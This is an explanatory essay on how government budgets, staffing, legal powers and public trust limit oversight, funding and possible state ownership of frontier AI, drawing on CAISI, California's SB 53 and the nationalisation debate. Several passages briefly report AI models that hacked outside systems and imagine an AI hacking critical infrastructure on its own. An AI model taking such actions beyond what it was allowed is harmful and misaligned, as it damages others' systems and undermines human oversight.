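# State capacity and public budgets as limits on what governments can do about frontier AI

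## What governments are asked to do about frontier AI, and what state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some states can tax, police and build roads across their whole territory while others pass laws that are widely ignored outside the capital. It has lately become a practical concern for artificial intelligence, as legislators, researchers and some AI companies want governments to fund AI, oversee the firms that develop it and write rules for them. Many of these governments carry heavy debts, have lost the confidence of much of the public and employ few people who understand the technology. People disagree about how much those conditions limit what a government can do, partly because they use the same complaint, that government "can't", to describe several different shortages.

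### Who builds frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. Lawmakers need a fixed definition, and California adopted one in 2025. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, the state defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models with yearly revenues above $500 million. A state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions. This is a sensible precaution, because a rule tied to training scale alone will miss some of what makes models more capable. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that recent gains also came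 from further training after the main run and from giving models more computing time to answer.

Private companies build most of these models, chiefly in the United States and China. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, Quartz reported. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. A small number of countries, companies and deals account for much of the investment that Stanford HAI counts. The private figure for China, $12.4 billion, understates Chinese spending because government funds supply a good deal of capital there. By 2025 states owned or co-owned 85 large AI computing clusters in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and two in South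 Asia. Private owners still hold most of the world's large-scale capacity.

### Funding, supervising and regulating

A government can fund, supervise or regulate AI, and a country may be well equipped for one of these jobs but badly equipped for another.

Funding means building or buying AI systems and computing power. It takes the most money and the least new law. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the US government made this pledge in July 2026, on the same day that the White House's senior science adviser said total federal research funding would decline in 2027. To carry out such a pledge, the government needs an act of Congress to provide the money, and it needs officials who can tell good projects from bad ones. Earlier US grants were small. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 AI grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median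 of $304,000, which is enough for a research project but far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

Supervising means testing models and monitoring the companies. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Supervision requires, above all, skilled people and access to the models. ABC News compared it to car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. But while that agency can buy the cars it tests, an office that wants to test a model before release has to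 get it from the company, and American companies hand models over voluntarily.

Regulating means making and enforcing rules, and the scarce resource for this is legal power. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, contains the definitions above. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into duties that the state can enforce. Passing such a law costs very little, but enforcing it costs more because it takes people who can read the reports and recognize evasive ones. SB 53 also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing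 platform for AI research. This part of the law is a matter of funding rather than regulation, since the machines still have to be paid for after the platform is designed.

Private American investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly 28,600 times the $10 million a year that CAISI gets for testing. This ratio does not show that CAISI is too small, because the investment went to AI companies of every kind and covered everything they buy, whereas CAISI tests finished models that others have paid to train, which costs far less than building them. The gap between the American and British testing bodies' budgets is better evidence of whether CAISI is too small, because the two do similar work, but it does not measure their results.

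### What state capacity consists of

The best-known account of state capacity comes from the sociologist Michael Mann, whose *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann's example of a ruler with the first but little of the second is the Red Queen of *Alice*, who could have anyone nearby beheaded but had difficulty reaching people once they were out of sight. A modern tax office is the opposite case. It has no such power over people's lives, but it has records of what they earn and collects tax at source.

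State capacity, as most scholars now use the term, is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Three parts of it matter for AI. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise money by taxing and borrowing and direct it to a purpose. Administrative capacity is the staff, skills, equipment and procedures a government uses to act. Legal authority is the power to demand information, set rules, inspect and punish. A state can have one without another. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course*, observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

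Mann argued that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. If he was right, a rich democracy's general competence, such as its skill at collecting tax from wage earners, is weak evidence that it can manage a handful of very wealthy AI companies. The techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage and fast communication, also belong to society as a whole, so a society can grow more capable without its state becoming stronger relative to private groups. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, points out that the links through which a state reaches firms also give those firms ways to contest what it does. For example, the California Assembly recorded opposition to SB 53 from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and support from one frontier developer, Anthropic.

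Mann's account leaves open why some states acquire these abilities and others do not. The economists Besley and Persson (2009), in *The origins of state capacity*, treat capacity as an investment. Their model has two periods. In each, a government chooses a tax rate *t* and a level *p* at which the courts enforce private contracts, but it cannot choose freely:

*t* ≤ τ and *p* ≤ π

Here τ stands for fiscal capacity and π for "legal capacity", which means the ability to protect one private party against another. This differs from legal authority over companies, which is what matters for AI. Taxes have a ceiling because people can earn a fraction 1 − τ of their returns off the books. Building a tax administration raises τ, and courts, judges and property registers raise π. A government in the first period inherits both ceilings and can pay to raise them for the second, though each further increase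 costs more than the last. It must pay before it knows how valuable public spending will be or which of two rival groups will then be in power.

In Besley and Persson's model, states invest more when they expect to need something that benefits everyone, when politics is stable, and when institutions make the ruling group weigh other people's interests. War is the standard example of a common need. Britain introduced its first income tax in the 1798 budget, under pressure from the wars with France, and the United States introduced its first in 1861, during its civil war. The two capacities also reinforce each other. Better courts let businesses borrow more, which raises output, so a given tax rate brings in more money. Besley and Persson call their cross-country evidence preliminary, and it consists of correlations, so the model is better read as a disciplined way of thinking about the problem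 than as established history.

Besley and Persson's model fits AI oversight rather well. A government that hires people to test AI models today pays for something whose worth depends on events it cannot foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Xavier discusses, calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma": early action may lock in weak measures, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Under Besley and Persson's model, a government that waits may also lack the means to act when the proof arrives.

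### Measuring capacity

Nobody can observe capacity directly, so researchers infer it. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), combined 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue as a share of the economy, how often a country holds a census, police numbers and expert ratings of the civil service. They assumed that each indicator *x* is a noisy measure of a hidden quantity *y*, so that *x* = *c* + λ*y* + error, and then estimated *y* for each country and year. They distinguished three dimensions of capacity in theory (extracting revenue, coercion and administration), expected them to support one another, and tested whether they could separate them in the data. States that are good at one tend to be good at the others, and the model converged reliably only when they allowed for a single dimension.

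That result is useful for comparing Denmark with Chad but not much help for AI. A country could collect taxes very well and have nobody who can test a language model, and a single national score would not show it. None of the 21 indicators directly measures that kind of technical skill. Individual indicators also mislead. Hanson and Sigman note that among states able to tax heavily, the level of tax reflects a policy choice. A large army may be a sign of insecurity, and expert ratings can reflect how well a country's economy is doing instead of how well its officials work. Agreement between indexes doesn't settle much either. *Measures of state capacity* compared seven common measures and found that they correlate highly but can still lead to completely different statistical conclusions, because they disagree sharply about particular countries.

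### How public money reaches an agency

A country's fiscal capacity is also a poor guide to whether a small office gets funded, because most public spending follows rules that nobody revisits each year. In the United States, mandatory spending, such as pensions and health insurance, goes to whoever qualifies until Congress changes the law. Congress must approve discretionary spending, which covers research and most regulators, every year. A single bill can include both. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $1,787 billion for fiscal year 2027, of which about $210 billion, or 12 per cent, is base discretionary funding.

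Congress provides discretionary money through appropriations, which are legal permissions to spend and can be very specific. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would give one trade office $590 million. At least $16.4 million of that would have to go to enforcing duties against Chinese goods, $102 million would stay available for an extra year, and $12 million would come from fees the office collects. An authorisation establishes a programme and may set how much Congress can later provide, but it does not provide the money itself.

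CAISI depends on the same yearly bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular discretionary funding for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and others. CAISI's $10 million would be about 1/8,000 of that. The committee's draft is dated 12 November 2026, six weeks after the start of the fiscal year it would fund. An office that learns its budget so late will struggle to plan its hiring, even if the country is solvent.

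Public debt is what a government has borrowed and not yet repaid, and the deficit is what it adds to that debt in a year. Interest on the debt takes a share of revenue before any new programme is funded, and lenders may want higher rates as the debt grows. These effects could matter a great deal to a programme that costs tens of billions, but they don't make a $10 million one unaffordable. A large debt can also make legislators hostile to new spending of any size.

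### Unable or unwilling

An agency may lack money because its government cannot fund it or because its government chooses not to, and the two cases look much the same from outside. For this reason, Hanson and Sigman warn against judging a state's capacity by its effects on society. In *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, Dincecco and Wang likewise call capacity "latent" because states do not always use all of it.

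CAISI offers a partial answer. The evidence on money suggests unwillingness more than inability. Britain has a much smaller economy but spends about eight times as much on the same job, and the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in science in 2026. Some legislators clearly want a stronger office. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but in November ABC News still gave the allocation as $10 million. The evidence on staffing is less clear. The office lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Being unable to find a qualified director shows a lack of administrative capacity, while firing one within days is a choice, though the effect on the office's work is similar.

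The distinction between unwillingness and inability also blurs over time. In Besley and Persson's model, the limit on what a state can do today results from earlier decisions about what capacity to build. Dincecco and Wang describe how high-caste elites in early twentieth-century India weakened the state's power to tax before lower castes gained the vote, because they feared what the new voters would ask for. Their successors were then unable to meet those demands. Inability can also cause unwillingness, since legislators have little reason to grant strong powers to an office they think too weak to use them. The two are easiest to tell apart when an office receives new money. If it still cannot hire, capacity was the obstacle, but if it fills its posts within months, the obstacle was the earlier decision not to pay.

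### Political trust

Political trust is the share of people who say in surveys that they expect government to do what is right, or to do a given task well. It could raise or lower state capacity but is not part of it.

Taxation is the oldest way that public trust affects state capacity. A government spends less collecting taxes from people who pay willingly than from people it has to chase, and voters who distrust the state may refuse it new revenue for AI or anything else. Mann thought that "despotically weak" but participatory Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. That suggests governments can achieve some things through consent instead of command, although consent is easier to win when a country is fighting for survival. Trust also affects recruitment. People who could earn far more at an AI company have to want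 to work for the state, and both the pay and a low opinion of government may put them off.

Trust might also affect compliance. Where testing is voluntary, a supervisor depends on a few companies trusting it to protect their secrets and treat them fairly, which surveys of the general public don't measure. Public trust matters for official findings, because a warning about a model helps only if people believe it and act on it. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That might help it test models better, but people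 might be less likely to believe its results.

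## Could a state own or run frontier AI? The arguments on each side

The most demanding proposal for governments in this field is that they own the companies that train frontier models, or train such models themselves. Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company, with or without paying for it. A government could also run its own project and leave the companies in private hands. Some people think a modern state could do neither, because of the price, legal obstacles and a shortage of officials who could manage the work. Others think governments look incapable until something alarms them, and then find money and use powers that few people expected.

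### The case that a state project is out of reach

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions for frontier AI. Two are modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites and the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and another is a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Belfield prefers that partnership to nationalisation or a fully state-run equivalent of the Manhattan Project, which he calls "very unlikely", citing cost, legal challenges, and a lack of state capacity, ideology and practice.

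A government needs fiscal capacity to meet the cost and legal authority to withstand legal challenges, while ideology affects what it wants to do. Lack of practice reflects both ability and willingness. Belfield writes that the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades and so has little experience of them. In Besley and Persson's terms, it stopped investing in that ability and would have to invest again to rebuild it before using it.

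Belfield thought that buying the companies at market rates would cost trillions of dollars, and 2026 prices support this estimate. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking private funding at about $1.4 trillion. Together, these valuations come to about $3.4 trillion, excluding Google and Meta. A government that paid $1.4 trillion for OpenAI would own a company worth that much if it kept its value under the new owner, but it might not. Belfield notes that much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares, and technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index, so a policy that stopped them profiting from AI could damage the whole stock market. The government would also have to keep investing.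 Belfield expected a leading computing cluster in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some on the American left answer the cost objection by proposing that the government acquire AI companies, or stakes in them, for little or no money. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for expropriation and would give the owners "$20 and bus fare". *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over after investors lose faith, presumably when the companies would be cheapest. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares instead of cash (Fortune, 2026). These proposals remove much of the fiscal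 obstacle to ownership but create a legal one, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the companies would certainly sue. If investors had abandoned a company because it was losing money, the state would also have to cover its losses.

Many opponents would object even if the state could afford the companies and run them well. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition makes these choices better. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, warned against nationalisation in June (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).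 In September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Since the administration is reluctant even to regulate these companies, it is a long way from buying them.

Another sceptical argument is that even if AI will be vital to military power, state control of the industry doesn't follow. Armies also need electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and governments mostly buy them. They can do so because the secrets come in the last few steps of making a weapon. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right blueprints and engineers, so the state guards those and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because governments oversee nearly the whole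 chain. On this view, a frontier model is more like electricity, an input that becomes a weapon only after somebody combines it with secret data and specialised tools.

That reading was reasonable in 2024, when models needed a lot of additional software to do useful work, but events in 2026 have weakened it. Thierer recounts that Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and Basu mentions OpenAI models that hacked outside systems. If a general-purpose model can do such damage with little added to it, a government can't protect itself by guarding only the last steps. It may then want to control which models companies release and how well they secure them, though it could do that without owning anything.

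### How often the US government has controlled major innovations

As a rough historical check on these arguments, one exploratory estimate looks at how often the US government controlled important innovations between 1886 and 2023. It uses a list of innovations compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The government counts as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. A joint project with companies can qualify, but ordinary regulation does not. The totals include fractions because several actors sometimes shared control of one innovation.

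| Innovations | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Frontier AI is expensive, so the estimate gives the costly cases three times the weight of the others, which raises the overall figure to 31 per cent. The cases show no clear decline in government control over time. This is some evidence against the view that large state projects are a thing of the past, but with so few cases, a real decline could easily go unnoticed.

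Readers of the estimate found several weaknesses in it. It treats the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers were private inventors, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government in the Second World War. It treats the decoding of the human genome the same way, although the government started, directed and largely funded that work. Counting both as government-controlled would raise the overall share from 28 to about 35 per cent. The list also mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single laboratory results, and it leaves out the F-35 fighter. A deeper problem, which the aeroplane illustrates, is that the answer depends on which stage of development one looks at. Private inventors can make the first working version of something that a government later takes over, and private developers have already taken frontier AI past that first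 stage.

Even so, the figures suggest that both "very unlikely" and "inevitable" are too confident as readings of the past. Contractors finished only 22 per cent of the innovations that the government controlled, and government employees finished the rest. Hardly anyone today expects AI researchers to become civil servants, so a state AI project would probably have to rely on contractors, which was the less common arrangement in the past.

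### The case that governments find the means when they see a threat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for the opposite view in 2024, in *The Project*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument is mainly a prediction that a government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it. Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would "almost never" advocate heavy government involvement in technology.

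The argument begins with the forecast that models will keep improving by large steps until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work, and then superintelligence, which far exceeds them. On this view, superintelligence would be so decisive in war that a lead of a few months could settle a conflict, and the existing American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Officials don't need to believe any of this in advance, because evidence will accumulate until scientists, executives and politicians agree, probably after a frightening demonstration such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. They will then refuse to leave such a weapon to a start-up.

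Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for a state to take control of frontier AI. He argues that private companies can't protect their models from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He also thinks a chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that constitutions, courts and military norms have restrained governments for far longer than any AI company's special governance structure has existed. Finally, safety decisions would have to be made too quickly for ordinary regulation. An official might have only days to decide whether to delay a training run because of ambiguous warning signs, while intelligence reports suggest that a rival is catching up.

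Aschenbrenner answers the objection that Washington is too dysfunctional to run frontier AI with two precedents. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The atomic bomb project began just as badly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and for much of 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full effort began only that December. A government that looks slow and incompetent today may therefore be at the same stage as Washington in 1940.

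The Covid response drew mainly on fiscal capacity, so it is little evidence of whether officials could run a laboratory. The Manhattan Project shows that they could, but in a wartime economy where its director could claim critical materials ahead of almost everyone else. The government acted in both cases, but Belfield gives an example where it held back. US governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, and to a lesser extent for the 2008 financial crisis and Covid, but they have repeatedly declined to borrow trillions for clean energy and have tried to attract private investment instead. Belfield thinks politicians will see AI, like climate change, as a long-term challenge and will be glad to let investors keep paying.

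Aschenbrenner is also less sure that the government has the administrative capacity than that it has the money. He concedes that it might manage superintelligence badly and calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question, but argues only that the alternative is worse.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, took up part of the idea within months. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* reproduces the text. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers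 must fill first. Despite the reference to the Manhattan Project, both measures would have the government buy from private firms. With multiyear authority, a large data centre would not depend on yearly appropriations, but the Commission set no budget.

Others have since used the phrase "Manhattan Project" even more loosely. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, describes a project in which companies do most of the building while the Army speeds up contracts, lends engineers and guards the sites, all things the state already does.

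Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want a huge public programme, but they would model it on the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. They think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model because it was secret, military and built for one use, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. They fear that a secret project would concentrate power, destroy public trust and start a race to build power plants and data centres, something China does very well. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today.

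An Apollo for AI would have seven aims: spreading AI through the economy, with advice centres for small firms like those agricultural agencies run for farmers; building civilian uses such as personalised education; funding research that companies neglect; improving safety and security; creating national data sets; expanding energy supply; and conducting careful diplomacy with China. Almost none of this requires the state to own or train a frontier model, but it does require competent officials in a dozen fields at once, who may be harder to find than $100 billion. Chessen and Martell concede that such a programme might seem unrealistic while the administration is shrinking the federal government, but they argue that the administration needs one to achieve its own aim of American dominance in AI.

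### What has happened to Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner dated these predictions, so people can check them. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn sombre and everyone would ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, an "intelligence explosion" of AI improving AI would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

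The technical part has held up fairly well. In September 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reported that an OpenAI model outperformed doctoral-level experts on advanced science questions. The alarming demonstrations also came, in the form of the hacking incidents and the model that Anthropic held back. Officials have also begun to discuss state control openly. Early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In June, senior officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about government shareholdings.

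The government has responded quite differently from the forecast. On 29 September 2026, after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). The one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The labs have not merged, no research team has moved to a secure site, and Congress has not appropriated trillions.

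Aschenbrenner's window for the project runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast has not failed. But in the first test of the mechanism behind it, officials who could see serious incidents chose self-regulation. Aschenbrenner could reply that the threat isn't close enough yet. That may be true, but anyone can say it after any incident that doesn't lead to a state project, so the dates are a better test of the forecast than the mechanism is.

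### Forms of control between full ownership and none

The two sides disagree less about the form of a project than their language suggests. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect literal nationalisation, and compares the likely relationship between the government and AI companies to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Belfield's model is the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. *Soft Nationalization* likewise calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and predicts that state control will grow gradually.

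**Purchase contracts** require the least from a government: an ordinary budget and officials who can specify what they want and test what they get. The government gains influence as a customer, but the supplier can refuse its terms. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach) reports that Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network that evening. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (Duffy) points out that within hours the United States was bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. The government could punish Anthropic and quickly find another supplier, but it was relying on Anthropic's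 tools at the time.

**Shareholdings** would cost the government very little if companies donated the shares. OpenAI has suggested giving it a 5 per cent stake, worth about $70 billion at the valuation the company sought in September, and hopes other laboratories will give something similar. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. A small stake brings little control and may weaken oversight. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial incentive to help the companies grow, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. The government can delay a release without owning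 shares, as it did with an OpenAI model days before the company's suggestion was reported. Senator Sanders's bill goes much further, calling for half of the voting shares. The government would need new legal authority to acquire them, and then people who knew how to use the votes.

With **shared facilities**, the state owns computing centres and others use them. OODA Loop describes a version based on the Atomic Energy Commission, in which the government owns the infrastructure and companies operate it, and argues that this would stifle innovation. The "public AI" proposal quoted in Lockwood's notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI* would have the state own and operate layers such as cloud infrastructure and model development, and regulate companies like utilities. Either version would depend mainly on fiscal capacity, but also on the ability to secure land, permits and electricity.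 The difficulty is the scale of spending required. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million by Belfield's figures, a fraction of one per cent of what a frontier cluster may cost by 2030. Aschenbrenner considers a public cloud for academics costing a few hundred million dollars irrelevant. It would not be a means of controlling frontier AI, though it could still be useful for research.

A **partnership** spreads the cost among governments, companies and investors. In Belfield's version, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and expand if it went well. The US government would make the main decisions, and allies and companies could object or leave. The government needs less legal authority because the companies join willingly and expect to profit. But it needs contract managers who can deal on equal terms with the best-informed suppliers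 in the world for decades. The F-35 is a discouraging precedent, since Belfield puts its initial cost at $400 billion and calls it notorious for overruns and delays. Belfield ranks the allied partnership first for legitimacy, safety and keeping the peace, but last for feasibility, behind both private and national projects.

A partnership may be the only way for America's allies to gain a stake in frontier AI. Britain and the European Union can't nationalise companies based in California. The allies do have some leverage, since the Netherlands has ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and Britain and Canada have researchers. Belfield thinks these countries could in theory start a rival project, and reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. But the East Asian allies depend on American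 protection, so the threat of a rival project isn't very credible.

A **merger of private projects under state direction** needs every kind of capacity at once. Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to agree to it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). If they refused, the government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president might use the Act to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies, and could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere by taking most of the advanced chips. It is contested whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts, and Belfield reads the Act as mostly a power to put government orders first. A merged project would also need people able to govern it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop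 a training run, a separate team to estimate the risks, and a protected channel for staff who disagree. Belfield's partnership could also lead to a merger, since its later stages absorb the remaining private projects and may reserve the best chips for the partnership.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute depends on whether politicians will treat AI as an emergency. During Covid, Congress and lenders showed that they can produce trillions of dollars in a few weeks, so the cost objection loses most of its force if politicians see AI the same way. If they instead treat AI like clean energy, private investors will keep paying for it and will keep most of the control. The evidence from 2026 favours the clean energy comparison, but it comes from one administration that was hostile to regulation from the start.

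The sides also disagree about what the companies would do under pressure. Aschenbrenner's merger depends on the companies agreeing to it, perhaps reluctantly, while Belfield expects any company to sue if the government tries to force it. No court has ruled on whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to take over frontier training, so the extent of its legal authority is unknown.

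The two sides also disagree about whether a state could protect and staff a project better than a company can. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs. Foreign states would be harder to stop. Governments know how to provide better security, but their methods include intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and work in cramped, windowless rooms. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers would accept them out of duty, as the scientists at Los Alamos did. Unlike those scientists, however, AI researchers may have to give up shares in a trillion-dollar company.

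Both arguments assume that better models will keep needing far more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or if better algorithms made training cheaper. If training became cheaper, more governments could afford a state project, but more companies could also train frontier models outside it. A government that had concentrated its money and chips in one project would then control a smaller share of frontier AI than it had intended.

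## How much oversight should a constrained state attempt? Three views

Few governments can own the companies that train frontier AI, so most have to decide how closely to oversee them. People who agree that the state is short of money, specialists and public confidence draw different conclusions. Some want to build up the state's abilities before writing strict rules. Others would rather leave most oversight to companies, courts and existing laws. A third group thinks that a state too weak to supervise dangerous work closely has all the more reason to forbid it.

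### Building capacity before writing strict rules

The fullest case for starting with capacity comes from two researchers in AI law, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years.
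- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
- A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it can ignore most of what follows. Their argument depends most on the fourth assumption. Besley and Persson's model of investment in capacity has much the same logic.

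Most of the concrete proposals would give officials better information. Companies would publish what they can without harming their business and report more sensitive findings privately to a federal office. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could tell a designated agency about serious dangers even if no one had broken the law. California's SB 53 protects only some staff who work on catastrophic risks, and a bipartisan federal bill would go further.

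Winter and Bullock would also write CAISI into law with more money and a wider mandate, set voluntary security standards for AI laboratories, and create a reserve corps of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency. They oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws until Congress has decided what to put in their place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban from a bill.

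Winter and Bullock object to strict rules now because they think legislators are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition as needed.

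People who distrust regulators reply that an agency given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the risk, but answer that elected politicians should supervise the agency and that the powers to test models and hire experts are hard to abuse. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them to concentrate power. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be using wartime powers to punish a company over a contract. That dispute also weakens the objection, because officials already had the powers they used against Anthropic, and keeping the testing office small would not have restrained them.

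### What a 5 per cent chance is worth

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of wasting its budget, a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

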